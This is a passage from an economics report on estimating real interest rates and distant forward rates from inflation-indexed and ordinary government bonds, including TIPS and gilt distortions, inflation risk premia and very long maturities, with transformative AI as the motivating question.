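| Andreasen and colleagues, individual bonds | US, up to 10 years, 1997–2013 | 0.34 | – |
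| Liberty Street Economics, swap gap | US, 5-year, 2004–2023 | 0.30 | – |
| Pflueger and Viceira, regression | UK, 20-year, 1999–2014 | 0.50 | Briefly negative in crisis, 0.1 at end of 2014 |
| D'Amico and colleagues, term-structure model | UK | – | Nearly 2.5 in crisis |

The British estimates for the crisis contradict each other. The regression treats index-linked gilts as liquid because trading in them was unusually heavy, but in the model their yields were far above what ordinary gilts implied. Neither estimate is safe to use as a correction for those months.

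All of these samples end by 2023. If the average US premiums still apply, the riskless ten-year real rate in November 2026 was between 2.3% and 2.6%, before any other correction. There is some evidence that changes in liquidity haven't driven the recent rise in real yields. In the TIPS-only models of Christensen and Rudebusch, the expected real short rate rose by a percentage point or more from its low, with or without an adjustment for liquidity.

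The liquidity premium on 30-year bonds matters most for distant forward rates, but most estimates of liquidity premiums only cover maturities up to ten years. If liquidity adds 0.3 percentage points to the 20-year yield and 0.4 to the 30-year yield, the forward rate for years 20 to 30 is 0.6 points too high.

### Are TIPS cheap or are ordinary Treasuries dear?

The price gap shows that TIPS are cheap relative to ordinary Treasuries, but not which of the two is mispriced. In the swap example, the riskless real rate is 1.9% if the ordinary bond is correctly priced and 2.2% if the TIPS is. Subtracting the premium from the TIPS yield gives the riskless real rate only in the first case.

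Pflueger and Viceira say that they assign the whole premium to TIPS by assumption. Kim and colleagues make a similar assumption by defining the true real yield as the one consistent with ordinary yields.

There is evidence that ordinary Treasuries are expensive, especially the newest ones. Owners can use them as collateral to borrow cheaply. Pflueger and Viceira obtained figures from Michael Fleming and Neel Krishnan showing that, from 2004 to 2010, owners of the newest Treasuries could borrow against them at 35 basis points below the usual rate for secured loans. The saving was 6 basis points on older Treasuries and zero on TIPS. The Federal Reserve's fitted curve for ordinary bonds leaves out the newest issues, so cheaper borrowing probably explains only about 6 basis points of a gap measured from that curve.

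Demand for ordinary Treasuries also jumps in bad times. When the extra yield on older Treasuries rises by 12 basis points (one standard deviation), ten-year breakeven inflation falls by about 11 basis points. Pflueger and Viceira interpret this as a flight to the newest Treasuries, which doesn't benefit TIPS even though the same government backs them. So some of the liquidity premium in TIPS is a premium on the price of ordinary bonds, and subtracting all of it from the TIPS yield would make the estimated riskless rate too low.

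### The convenience yield

Arvind Krishnamurthy and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen studied how yields respond to the supply of government debt and estimated that the safety and ease of trading of ordinary Treasuries lowered their yields by an average of 73 basis points between 1926 and 2008.

The convenience yield matters because the theory linking growth to real rates concerns an asset that people value only for its payments. TIPS presumably share the part of the convenience yield that comes from safety, but little of the part that comes from easy trading. If the safety part and the liquidity premium are both 0.3 percentage points, they cancel, and the raw TIPS yield is a better estimate of the riskless rate than the liquidity-adjusted yield.

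A convenience yield can also change for reasons unrelated to expected short rates. When the government borrows heavily, Treasuries become less scarce and investors will give up less yield to own them, so real yields rise.

Indexed bonds also attract pension funds because the pensions they owe often rise with prices. A British reform in 2004 required pension funds to discount their liabilities at long-term real rates, and Pflueger and Viceira cite research finding that this increased demand for index-linked gilts. Pension funds mostly want long maturities, so their demand can lower distant forward rates by more than it lowers yields. Andreasen and colleagues allow for such demand by letting the liquidity factor turn negative, which means that investors pay extra for a bond that hedges their liabilities.

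### Default risk

A government that borrows in its own currency can print money to repay ordinary bonds, but inflation doesn't reduce the real value of what it owes on indexed ones. Investors may therefore want some compensation for default risk even from the US.

Liberty Street Economics argues that default risk, rather than poor liquidity, explains most of the TIPS–Treasury gap since 2009. Roussellet's argument depends on prices jumping when the government defaults. Suppose prices double and the government pays only 80% of what it owes. On $100 of principal, a TIPS holder is due $200 and receives $160. Someone with an ordinary bond and an inflation swap receives $80 from the government and the full $100 from the swap, which is protected by collateral, for a total of $180. Because TIPS holders would lose more in such a default, they require a higher yield beforehand.

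Roussellet finds that the gap is larger when government debt is high relative to GDP and when insurance against a US default is expensive, even after accounting for TIPS liquidity and the limits on arbitrage. He then estimates a model that includes both default and liquidity. In this model, the 2008 spike comes mostly from liquidity and later gaps mostly from default.

The evidence for the mechanism is weak. Roussellet calls the assumed jump in inflation highly speculative, since nothing like it has happened in the US for almost a century. The insurance market has also shrunk sharply over the past decade, and its data consist of quoted prices rather than trades. The debt ratio has mostly risen since 2009, so it will correlate with anything else that has trended over the same years. Default risk probably contributes something to TIPS yields, but how much is unclear.

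Default risk could matter more for distant rates. If investors see a 0.2% chance of default each year and expect to lose 40% when it happens, default risk adds about 0.08 percentage points to TIPS yields. If they think the annual chance will rise to 1% after year 20, it adds 0.19 points to the 30-year yield and 0.4 points to the forward rate for years 20 to 30. News about AI may change these beliefs by making US debt look safer, an argument examined in a later section.

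### The lag in the inflation adjustment

The lag is two and a half months because, on the first day of each month, the Treasury uses the price index for three months earlier, which measures prices around the middle of that month. For the days in between, the Treasury interpolates. A buyer therefore receives compensation for inflation in the two and a half months before the purchase, but not for inflation in the bond's last two and a half months.

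If recent inflation ran at an annual rate of π₀, investors expect a rate of π₁ just before maturity, and the lag is L years, the quoted real yield on an n-year zero-coupon bond is too low by

(π₀ − π₁)·L/n.

Suppose inflation has been running at 8% a year and investors expect 2% in the distant future. The buyer collects about 1.67% for two and a half months of inflation that has already happened, and later gives up 0.42% for two and a half months of inflation at the lower rate. The net gain of 1.25% of principal lowers a two-year yield by 0.63 percentage points, a ten-year yield by 0.13 and a thirty-year yield by 0.04.

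The effect cancels out of a forward rate between two distant years, because the calculation divides one bond's price by the other's and the 20-year and 30-year bonds carry the same gain of 1.25%. A small effect would remain if investors expected inflation just before maturity to differ between the two bonds.

The lag usually gives statisticians time to publish the index before the Treasury needs it. A government shutdown prevented them from producing one for October 2025, and on 26 November the Treasury announced in *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* (2025) that it would apply its fallback rules. These rules assume that prices rose in the missing month at the average monthly pace of the previous year, which was about 0.25%. The substitute figure affected the adjustments for December 2025 and January 2026, but it makes almost no difference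 to long bonds, because their later payments depend on published figures.

### The deflation floor and the price index

When a TIPS matures, the Treasury repays either the indexed principal or the original face value, whichever is larger. This floor makes the bond more valuable and lowers its yield. It applies only to the principal, and it matters most for recently issued bonds with short maturities. If prices have already risen by 30% since a bond was issued, they would have to fall by 23% before the floor had any effect. The floor increases the repayment on a new thirty-year bond only if prices are lower in thirty years than today. British index-linked gilts have no such floor.

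The floor can complicate comparisons between bonds. When two TIPS mature on the same day, the newer one usually has a more valuable floor and better liquidity. Andreasen and colleagues therefore estimate the floor's value separately to avoid mistaking it for an effect of liquidity.

An indexed yield is also real only relative to the price index named in the bond's contract. TIPS use the consumer price index, which Kim and colleagues assume will rise about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which the Federal Reserve uses for its inflation target. On that assumption, every TIPS yield and forward rate is about 0.3 points higher when measured against the PCE index.

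The choice of index makes a bigger difference in Britain. Index-linked gilts follow the retail price index, which has tended to rise almost one percentage point a year faster than consumer prices because of an outdated formula. The authorities announced in 2020 that from 2030 the index will use the same methods as CPIH, a measure of consumer prices that includes housing costs. At the end of 2026, a ten-year index-linked gilt will follow the faster index for about three more years, which lowers its quoted real yield by about 0.3 points but does not affect the forward rate for years 10 to 20.

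British yields and forward rates quoted before investors began to anticipate the reform were almost a percentage point too low at every maturity, because investors expected the faster index to apply indefinitely. An unexpected announcement of the reform in 2020 would have raised the quoted thirty-year yield by about 0.6 percentage points without any change in expected real rates.

Measured against a riskless bond that people value only for its payments, the distortions are as follows:

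| Distortion | Effect on the indexed yield | Approximate size, in points | Larger at long maturities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor liquidity | Raises it | 0.3 to 0.6 on average in the US; 2 to 3.5 in 2008 | Unclear, since most estimates stop at 10 years |
| Convenience yield | Lowers it | 0.7 for ordinary Treasuries; probably less for TIPS | Possibly, where pension funds want long bonds |
| Default risk | Raises it | Uncertain; up to about 0.3 if it explains the whole average swap gap | Yes, if investors expect debt to become riskier |
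| Indexation lag | Lowers it after high inflation, raises it after low inflation | 0.13 at 10 years after inflation of 8% | No; it nearly cancels in distant forward rates |
| Deflation floor | Lowers it | Close to zero for older bonds | No |
| Price index, US | Lowers it relative to the Federal Reserve's preferred index | 0.3 | No; the same at all maturities |
| Price index, UK | Lowers it relative to consumer prices | Almost 1 for years before 2030 | No; it ends in 2030 |

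## Can ordinary bonds be used where indexed bonds are missing?

Britain first issued indexed bonds in 1981 and the US in 1997, and many countries have never issued any. Estimating real rates for other countries or earlier decades requires subtracting expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. This works fairly well for tracking how ten-year real rates change over several years, but badly for estimating the level of real rates in the 2040s and 2050s, because the standard surveys of expected inflation stop at ten years.

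Ordinary bonds offer far more data. Chow and colleagues have about 400 observations of indexed yields from 14 countries and about 2,000 of ordinary yields from 89. Ordinary bonds also trade more heavily, so poor liquidity distorts their prices less. The supply of indexed bonds isn't guaranteed to grow, since Canada stopped issuing them in 2022 and Germany in 2024.

### What an ordinary yield contains

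The yield on an ordinary bond has four main parts:

**ordinary yield = expected real short rates + real term premium + expected inflation + inflation risk premium.**

The first two parts make up the yield on an ideal indexed bond, and the last two make up breakeven inflation. The premia are net of convexity effects. The convenience yield and default compensation from the previous section are additional to these four parts. Where only ordinary bonds trade, economists can infer only the total yield from prices. They have three ways of removing inflation from it.

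The simplest method is to subtract a survey forecast of average inflation over the bond's life from the bond's yield. In *International Yield Comovements*, Bekaert and Ermolov (2023) cite earlier work in which surveys consistently beat other methods of predicting US inflation. But the subtraction leaves the inflation risk premium in the result, so a change in that premium looks like a change in real rates. Abrahams and colleagues studied 16 days on which the Federal Reserve made major announcements about its bond purchases after the 2008 crisis. Over those days, ten-year ordinary yields fell by 1.0 percentage point in total and indexed yields by 1.3. With an unchanged inflation forecast, this method would have missed about a quarter of the fall in indexed yields.

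Inflation swaps avoid this problem. The fixed rate on a swap includes both expected inflation and the inflation risk premium, so subtracting it from an ordinary yield removes both. Any margin dealers add to the fixed rate makes the resulting real rate too low. Joseph Haubrich, George Pennacchi and Peter Ritchken used swaps instead of TIPS to estimate the components of US yields, and Bekaert and Ermolov point out that this assumes a perfectly liquid swap market. A bigger drawback is that swaps trade mainly in places that already have indexed bonds. The euro area is a partial exception, but its swaps usually pay euro-area inflation, which can differ from inflation in any one member country.

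The third way is to estimate all four parts together in a joint model of yields and inflation. Without indexed bonds, such a model needs strong assumptions. In *The Term Structure of Real Rates and Expected Inflation*, Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2006) estimate one from ordinary US yields and inflation alone, assuming that the economy switches between four regimes. They also assume that bond prices allow no riskless profits. This ties long yields to the behaviour of short yields and inflation, which lets them separate real rates from inflation risk premia. To identify the average level of real rates, they set the inflation risk premium on the shortest bonds to zero. If the true premium was 0.2 percentage points, their estimate of the average real short rate is 0.2 points too high.

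| Method | What it removes | What remains besides the expected real short rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey forecast | Expected inflation, if investors agree with forecasters | Inflation risk premium and real term premium |
| Inflation swap | Expected inflation and inflation risk premium | Real term premium and an error from dealers' margins |
| Joint model | Everything except expected real short rates | Errors from the model's assumptions |

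### How Chow, Halperin and Mazlish measure real rates

Chow and colleagues use indexed bonds as their main measure and surveys as a supplement. In the November 2023 version of their paper, they subtract forecasts of inflation over the next ten years, taken from Consensus Economics surveys, from the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds. The series of forecasts covers about thirty years and came out twice a year before 2014 and quarterly since. The survey-based rates all have ten-year maturities, so the 15- and 20-year rates all come from indexed bonds. Halperin's 2024 thesis, *Essays in Monetary Policy and Growth*, describes the same two measures.

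They also try to remove default risk, which can badly distort real rates from older or riskier bonds. In a well-known series by the historian Paul Schmelzing, real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars. Chow and colleagues suspect this happened because lenders worried about being repaid.

To adjust for this, they use the price of insurance against default, which they have for 62 countries. If S is the annual cost of insuring a dollar of debt, T the maturity and R the share that bondholders recover, which they assume is 60%, the probability of default is

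P = 1 − e^(−S·T/(1 − R)).

Chow and colleagues convert the cost of default insurance into an annual probability of default and subtract that probability from the bond's yield. Taken literally, this subtracts too much, because bondholders lose only 40% in a default. If insurance costs 1% a year, the formula gives a 22% chance of default over ten years, or more than 2% a year. Bondholders need only about one percentage point of extra yield to cover that risk, which is what the insurance costs. Chow and colleagues report that their results remain significant and in the same direction when they subtract the insurance cost directly.

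Comparing their two measures gives some idea of how well the survey method works. When they regress real rates on expected growth, each extra percentage point of growth is associated with a real rate 0.6 points higher in the indexed data but only 0.2 points higher in the survey data. They attribute the difference partly to noise, because inflation risk and default risk are larger in emerging markets. But random noise in the real rate would worsen the fit without shrinking the coefficient, so either the errors are related to growth, as they would be if the method subtracts too much from the rates of fast-growing countries with risky debt, or the relationship is weaker in the additional countries.

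The survey-based regression predicts a ten-year real rate of about −1.5% for a country with expected GDP growth of 3%. This seems too low for an average over three decades, which is another sign that the levels are off.

The results look better in changes than in levels. Over five years, a one-point rise in expected growth goes with a rise in the real rate of 0.4 to 0.6 points in the indexed data and 0.8 to 0.9 in the survey data. Chow and colleagues prefer the results in changes because even large errors in a country's inflation risk premium and default adjustment cancel out if they are the same at both dates.

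To limit the influence of volatile periods, they drop observations in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys or the real rate by more than three points. The signs of the results don't depend on this, but the main estimates therefore describe small revisions to growth forecasts, while transformative AI would bring very large ones.

### Why the inflation risk premium can be positive or negative

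The sign of the inflation risk premium follows the same logic as the sign of the real term premium. An ordinary bond loses purchasing power when inflation is unexpectedly high, so the premium is positive if high inflation tends to come in bad times, as in the stagflation of the 1970s. The premium is negative if inflation tends to be high in booms and low in recessions, which is the usual pattern when swings in demand drive the economy, as in 2008.

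The stochastic discount factor M makes this precise. Let Π_n be total inflation over n years, i_n the ordinary yield and y_n the real yield. A dollar payable in year n will buy e^(−Π_n) units of today's consumption, so its price is E[M_n·e^(−Π_n)]. If inflation and the logarithm of M are jointly normal,

n·i_n = n·y_n + E[Π_n] + Cov(ln M_n, Π_n) − ½·Var(Π_n).

M is high in bad times, so the covariance is positive if inflation is also high then. The last term is a convexity effect, which most researchers either ignore or count as part of the premium. It is small at ten years but not at thirty. If investors' forecast of average inflation has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the effect lowers a ten-year yield by 0.05 percentage points and a thirty-year yield by 0.15.

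Suppose the next decade is equally likely to be good or bad, and investors value an extra unit of consumption 50% more in a bad decade. Inflation will average 3% in one case and 2% in the other, so expected inflation is 2.5%. Breakeven inflation is then 2.6% if the higher inflation comes in the bad decade and 2.4% if it comes in the good one. The premium is about a tenth of a percentage point in either direction. A larger premium would require bigger swings in inflation or investors who place an even higher value on consumption in bad times.

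### Estimates of the premium

The clearest historical change is in Britain, where Abrahams and colleagues estimated their model on bonds from 1985 to 2012. They found that the inflation risk premium declined steadily after the government adopted an inflation target in 1992, and dropped further around 1997 and 1998, when the Bank of England gained independence. Their estimate of the whole ten-year term premium, which also includes compensation for real-rate risk, fell from between one and two percentage points early in the sample to mostly negative values later. Subtracting survey forecasts of inflation from British yields would have made the fall in the inflation risk premium look like a fall in real rates. But the British model has no liquidity factor. If index-linked gilts became easier to trade over these years, that alone would have raised breakeven inflation, so the true fall in the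 premium may be larger than the estimate.

In their US estimates for 1999 to 2014, the premium for years 5 to 10 is positive on average but sometimes negative. It tends to be higher when forecasters disagree about inflation, when options imply more volatile bond prices and when unemployment is high.

Other estimates of the inflation risk premium for similar years range from slightly negative to about half a percentage point, and much of the disagreement comes from the liquidity correction. In Bekaert and Ermolov's averages for 2004 to 2019, for example, five-year ordinary Treasuries yielded 2.32% and five-year TIPS 0.48%, so breakeven inflation was 1.84%. Forecasters expected inflation of 2.26%, which is 0.42 points higher. In Britain and France, the gap was about 0.3 points. This gap equals the liquidity premium on indexed bonds minus the inflation risk premium, so if the US liquidity premium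 was between 0.3 and 0.6 points, the US inflation risk premium averaged between −0.1 and 0.2 points. Bekaert and Ermolov find that the inflation risk premium was significantly lower in the second half of the period than in the first in all three countries.

By the same arithmetic, the premium appears to have been higher since 2021. Ten-year breakeven inflation in the US reached about 3.0% in April 2022, when professional forecasters expected 2.5% to 2.8% over ten years. Adding 0.3 points for TIPS liquidity gives a premium of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points. By the end of 2024, the breakeven and the forecasts were both close to 2.3%, which leaves a premium of about 0.3 points. An increase makes sense because stocks and bonds fell together in 2022 as inflation rose, so investors had reason to associate inflation with bad times again. These figures are rough because they assume that investors agreed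 with forecasters and that the liquidity premium was at its average.

### Do real rates or inflation drive long yields?

Ang and colleagues found that expected inflation and the inflation risk premium explain about 80% of the variation in ordinary yields, at both short and long maturities. If they are right, a small error in measuring the inflation part can obscure the real rate. They also found that the real yield curve is nearly flat on average, at about 1.3%, and that the ordinary curve slopes upward only because the inflation risk premium grows with maturity. If so, an upward-sloping ordinary curve is not evidence that investors expect real rates to rise.

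Geert Bekaert, a co-author of that paper, reached the opposite conclusion about more recent years. With indexed bonds and surveys for the US, Britain and France, Bekaert and Ermolov found that real rates dominate the variation in ordinary yields. The averages for the two halves of their sample, which divides in mid-2012, show the pattern for five-year bonds:

| | Fall in ordinary yield, in points | Fall in indexed yield, in points |
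|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| France | 2.8 | 1.9 |

In the US and Britain, indexed yields fell by about as much as ordinary ones, so inflation can explain very little of the decline in ordinary yields. In France, it explains up to a third.

The difference in period probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Most of the data that Ang and colleagues use predate TIPS and include the great rise and fall of inflation in the 1970s and 1980s. By 2004, central banks had kept inflation low for years and expectations had settled. But Duffee's sample covers those earlier decades too, and he found that news about inflation explains little of the unexpected quarterly movement in yields. The two results are compatible because expected inflation that drifts up for a decade and down for the next contributes a lot to the total variation in yields but little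 to the surprise in any one quarter.

The later result has a weakness too, because it relies on long-run survey forecasts. These hardly move, so such a method will nearly always find that something else moved yields. Bekaert and Ermolov get the same answer from a term-structure model without surveys, but their model largely follows one by Abrahams and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues suspect makes expected inflation too steady. The table is better evidence because it depends on neither surveys nor a model.

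So errors in expected inflation are a fairly minor problem when estimating changes in real rates since about 2004. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* reports that long-run inflation expectations in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters have barely moved in recent years, while the equilibrium real rate implied by the survey has risen from about 1.0% to 1.7%. But for the 1970s and 1980s, any real rate taken from ordinary bonds depends heavily on how one estimates expected inflation.

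### From a thirty-year yield to a real rate

Suppose a thirty-year zero-coupon Treasury yields 5.0%, and forecasters expect inflation of 2.3% over the next ten years. The bond also runs for another twenty years that the survey doesn't cover. If inflation averages x in those years, average inflation over the bond's life is

(10 × 2.3 + 20 × x)/30.

A natural choice for x is also 2.3%, which is roughly what the Federal Reserve's 2% target means for consumer prices. But targets can change within thirty years. In 1996, the Federal Reserve had no announced target at all. The real yield also depends on the inflation risk premium, for which the estimates above suggest a range of about −0.2 to 0.5 percentage points:

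| Inflation risk premium | Later inflation of 2.0% | Later inflation of 2.3% | Later inflation of 3.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.1% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 0 | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.7% |

The real yield could be anywhere from 1.7% to 3.1%, and it still includes the real term premium. Where a thirty-year indexed bond exists, it gives a much more precise estimate than the table, even after allowing for the distortions in indexed yields. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin puts the US thirty-year real rate at 2.75%.

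The forward rate is even more uncertain. If the ten-year ordinary yield is 4.5%, the ordinary forward rate for years 10 to 30 is (30 × 5.0 − 10 × 4.5)/20 = 5.25%. Converting this to a real rate requires subtracting expected inflation for years 10 to 30, which the ten-year survey does not cover. Expected inflation of 2.0% over those years gives a real forward rate of 3.25%, and 3.0% gives 2.25%.

The range widens if the inflation risk premium grows with maturity, as Ang and colleagues found. If the premium is 0.2 points at ten years and 0.5 at thirty, it adds 0.65 points to the forward rate, and the lower figure becomes 1.6%. The range is then wider than 1.1 points, the most that a 20% chance of AI arriving during the window could add.

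In *AGI and the EMH*, the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) based their conclusion on real rates over 30 to 50 years. The 89-country data help test whether expected growth raises real rates, but they contain no real rate beyond ten years.

Extending a survey forecast is especially risky when studying AI's effects, because AI could change inflation as well as real rates. Suppose investors came to believe that AI would make goods cheaper and lower inflation by one percentage point from the late 2030s. Ordinary forward rates for those years would fall by a point even if expected real rates stayed the same. A researcher who kept assuming inflation of 2.3% would conclude that expected real rates had fallen by a point. If investors also expected AI to raise real rates by a point, ordinary forward rates wouldn't move.

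## What can be learned from maturities beyond thirty years?

In their forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish drew conclusions about the next thirty to fifty years, but few bonds last that long, and most of those that do are British. At the end of March 2026, the British bonds implied a real rate of about 0.5% for 2056 to 2076, two percentage points lower than for 2036 to 2056. Pension funds' demand for very long bonds probably explains more of that drop than any forecast about the 2060s. Property prices reflect real rates further into the future, but they also depend on rent growth and a premium for housing risk.

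### Which bonds exist

The US Treasury sells no bonds with maturities over thirty years, so US forward rates stop in the mid-2050s. Britain has by far the largest supply of longer indexed bonds. The figures below come from the UK Debt Management Office's *Quarterly Review April* (2026) and the Austrian Treasury's *Annual Review 2025* (2026).

| Bonds with more than 30 years left | Number | Amount outstanding | Last maturity |
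|---|---|---|---|
| British index-linked gilts, June 2026 | 6 | £92 billion | 2073 |
| British ordinary gilts, June 2026 | 8 | £180 billion | 2073 |
| Austrian ordinary bonds, December 2025 | 5 | €26 billion | 2120 |

The six index-linked gilts make up about 13% of Britain's indexed debt. What people call fifty-year gilts now have at most 47 years left.

Very long gilts also trade less than others. The DMO (2026) reports that dealers traded £1.8 trillion of ordinary gilts with maturities over fifteen years in 2025–26, 8% less than the year before, while trading in shorter ordinary gilts grew. Index-linked gilts of all maturities made up nearly a quarter of the market by value but only an eighth of the trading.

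Austrian law allows the government to borrow for up to 100 years. When Austria sold a bond maturing in 2120, investors ordered more than €17 billion of it at a yield of 0.88%, according to *Investors jump at Austria 100 year but long-term inflation fears grow* (McLellan, 2020). €5.8 billion of this bond is now outstanding. Austria sold only €250 million more of it in 2025, out of €45 billion of bond sales.

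Even a century bond's price depends heavily on payments in the nearer decades. The 2120 bond pays a coupon of 0.85%. At a yield of 3%, it would cost about 33 cents per euro of principal. Half of that would come from coupons in the first thirty years, and only a third from payments after year 50. The bond is also not indexed to inflation, so estimating a real rate from it requires an inflation forecast for almost a century.

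### Why pension funds buy long bonds at low yields

A pension fund whose payments rise with inflation can fix their cost by buying index-linked gilts that mature when the payments fall due. Since the fund isn't betting on real rates, it may buy the gilts even if their yield is well below the average short rate its managers expect.

Economists call this a preferred habitat. In a model by Dimitri Vayanos and Jean-Luc Vila, some investors want bonds of a particular maturity, and traders called arbitrageurs buy and sell across maturities to exploit differences in price. If the arbitrageurs didn't mind risk, they would trade until every bond had the same expected return as short-term lending. Because they do mind, the extra return they require on an n-year bond is

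extra return = A_n · a · σ² · Σ A_m·x_m.

Here A_n is the percentage fall in the bond's price when the short rate rises by one point, a is the arbitrageurs' risk aversion, σ² is the variance of changes in the short rate, and x_m is the amount of m-year bonds they hold. The sum measures their total exposure to rising rates. When pension funds buy long bonds, arbitrageurs hold fewer of them or sell them short, so the sum falls and may turn negative. Long yields then fall even though expected short rates haven't changed.

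In this simple version of the model, purchases at any maturity lower the extra return on all bonds, with the largest effect on those most sensitive to the short rate. If pension funds' demand also varies unpredictably, arbitrageurs face that risk too, and the effect is more concentrated around the maturities the funds buy.

Arbitrageurs don't remove the distortion because the possible losses are large relative to the expected profit. Suppose the yield on a fifty-year zero-coupon bond is half a percentage point below the average short rate that a trader expects. Selling the bond short and lending the proceeds earns about 0.5% a year on average. But if the yield falls by another half a percentage point, the bond's price rises by 28%, and the trader immediately loses more than fifty years' worth of expected profit.

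The British reform of 2004, which tied the value of pension promises to long-term yields, provides some of the best evidence on how pension funds' demand affects very long-dated bonds. Robin Greenwood and Vayanos studied what followed. The DMO sold its first fifty-year index-linked gilt in September 2005 at a real yield of about 1.1%, and by January 2006 the yield had fallen below 0.5%. Pension funds were buying heavily in those months, and little economic news could explain so large a fall in expected real rates over fifty years. Real rates did turn out to be very low, but mainly because of a financial crisis that few investors foresaw.

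Greenwood and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen later found a similar pattern across 26 countries. Thirty-year yields tend to be lower relative to ten-year yields in countries where pension funds and insurers have more assets relative to GDP. This comparison is weaker evidence than the British reform, since countries with large pension funds differ in other ways too.

### The gilt crisis of September 2022

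Pension funds had been buying gilts, but in 2022 many were forced to sell them. These funds had borrowed to buy more gilts than their own money would cover, a strategy known as liability-driven investment. Suppose a fund has £100 of its own money, borrows £200, and holds £300 of gilts, which lose 20% of their value when yields rise by one percentage point. After such a rise, the gilts are worth £240 and the fund still owes £200, which leaves it with £40. To get back to £3 of gilts for each £1 of its own money, it has to sell £120 of gilts, half its holding.

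Higher yields also reduce the present value of the pensions the fund must pay, so it isn't necessarily worse off overall. But it can't use that gain to satisfy its lenders.

On 23 September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Over three trading days, the yield on ordinary thirty-year gilts rose from about 3.8% to 5%. Thirty-year real yields, which had been close to zero, rose by well over a percentage point. As yields rose, pension funds had to sell gilts to raise cash, which pushed yields up further. The usual buyers of long gilts were other pension funds, and many of them were selling too.

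On 28 September, the Bank of England promised to buy long gilts over about two weeks, and the yield on ordinary thirty-year gilts fell by about a percentage point that day. Index-linked gilts slumped again in October, and the Bank extended its purchases to them. It bought about £19 billion of gilts in total and had sold them all by mid-January 2023.

The Bank's promise makes the episode a useful test because a two-week purchase programme could hardly change what investors expected short rates to be in the 2040s, yet it reversed most of the rise in ordinary yields within hours. Some of the initial rise probably reflected news, since the tax cuts meant more borrowing and a higher policy rate. Staff at the Bank later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to forced selling. On that estimate, treating that week's change in long real yields as a change in expected real rates would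 overstate the change in expectations by a factor of two or more.

Yields fell after the forced selling ended, but they later rose again. By the end of March 2026, the thirty-year real yield was 2.16%, higher than during the crisis, even though there was no comparable panic.

### Demand and issuance since the crisis

Pension schemes that promise a set income now want fewer long gilts. Most have closed to new members, so their remaining payments get nearer each year, and higher yields have made those payments cheaper to cover. In early 2026, pension funds and insurers held 20% of gilts and overseas investors held 34%.

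The DMO has responded by selling shorter bonds. In March 2025, it planned to cut ordinary gilts longer than fifteen years from nearly 20% of sales to 13%, the lowest share since 1990, according to Zawya's *UK bond chief hails important shift away from long dated issuance*. The final share was 11%, or £33 billion out of £304 billion. Half of the £33 billion came from a gilt that matures in January 2041, barely fifteen years after the sales.

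At a roundtable published by GlobalCapital (2026), the DMO suggested that weaker demand for long gilts might last beyond 2025–26. Stapleton (2026) reported in *Planned issuance of long-dated and index-linked gilts falls as DB demand drops* that the government had cut planned sales of both long and index-linked gilts for the following year. Between April and June 2026, the DMO sold no gilts maturing after 2049.

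Weaker demand raises long yields and smaller supply lowers them, so the net effect on the term premium is unclear. Neither change is direct evidence about expected short rates. Because there are no new sales, the longest gilts also get closer to maturity each year. If that continues, Britain will have no bonds with more than forty years left by the end of 2033.

### A forward rate for years 30 to 50

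At the end of March 2026, the DMO's fitted curve gave zero-coupon real yields of 1.50% at ten years, 2.16% at thirty and 1.51% at fifty. The usual formula turns the last two into a real forward rate for 2056 to 2076:

(50 × 1.51 − 30 × 2.16)/20 = (75.5 − 64.8)/20 = 0.5%.

The same calculation for years 10 to 30 gives 2.5%. Taken literally, these forward rates imply that investors expected real rates to fall by two points in the middle of the century. In a simple case where investors are uncertain by one percentage point about a permanent real rate, the convexity effect lowers the later forward rate by 0.4 points and the earlier one by 0.2, so it explains only about 0.2 points of the drop. Demand from pension funds could account for much of the rest, although a greater chance of extreme rates would increase the convexity effect.

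An error of 0.1 points in the fifty-year yield changes the forward rate by 0.25 points, and the same error in the thirty-year yield changes it by 0.15 points in the opposite direction. The effect of mispricing the fifty-year bond is easier to see in terms of its price:

| Fifty-year bond too expensive by | Error in its yield, in points | Error in the forward rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.02 | −0.05 |
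| 5% | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| 10% | −0.19 | −0.48 |
| 20% | −0.36 | −0.91 |

Ordinary trading costs therefore have little effect on this forward rate, because the error is spread over twenty years. Strong demand for one maturity is a bigger problem. The fifty-year real yield fell from about 1.1% to below 0.5% after September 2005, which raised the price of a fifty-year zero-coupon bond by more than 30%. If the thirty-year yield had stayed the same, the forward rate would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points. That fall is larger than the rise that a 20% chance of AI arriving during the window could cause.

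Mistakenly using the DMO's par yields, which are for coupon bonds that trade at face value, would give a forward rate of 1.0%, almost twice the correct figure. Those yields were 2.08% at thirty years and 1.63% at fifty on the same day. No gilt has fifty years left to maturity, so the last three years of the fitted curve are extrapolated.

Comparing ordinary and indexed gilts suggests how noisy these forward rates are. Over the year to March 2026, ordinary zero-coupon yields rose by 0.30 percentage points at thirty years and 0.52 points at fifty, which raised the ordinary forward rate for years 30 to 50 by 0.85 points. The indexed forward rate hardly changed, so the implied inflation rate for those years, including any risk premium, rose from about 2.3% to 3.1%, while ten-year breakeven inflation rose by only 0.06 points.

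It is hard to think of news that would change expected inflation in the 2060s by so much more than expected inflation over the next decade. An error of 0.35 points in a single fifty-year yield would produce the whole change. Such an error seems more likely in the ordinary yield because it moved more, but the comparison can't rule out offsetting errors in the indexed yield.

### Extrapolated rates in insurance rules

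European insurers have to value obligations that last longer than most bonds. For the euro, the insurance rules in force in 2026 use market rates for maturities up to twenty years. Beyond that, a formula moves forward rates towards the "ultimate forward rate", which they almost reach by year 60.

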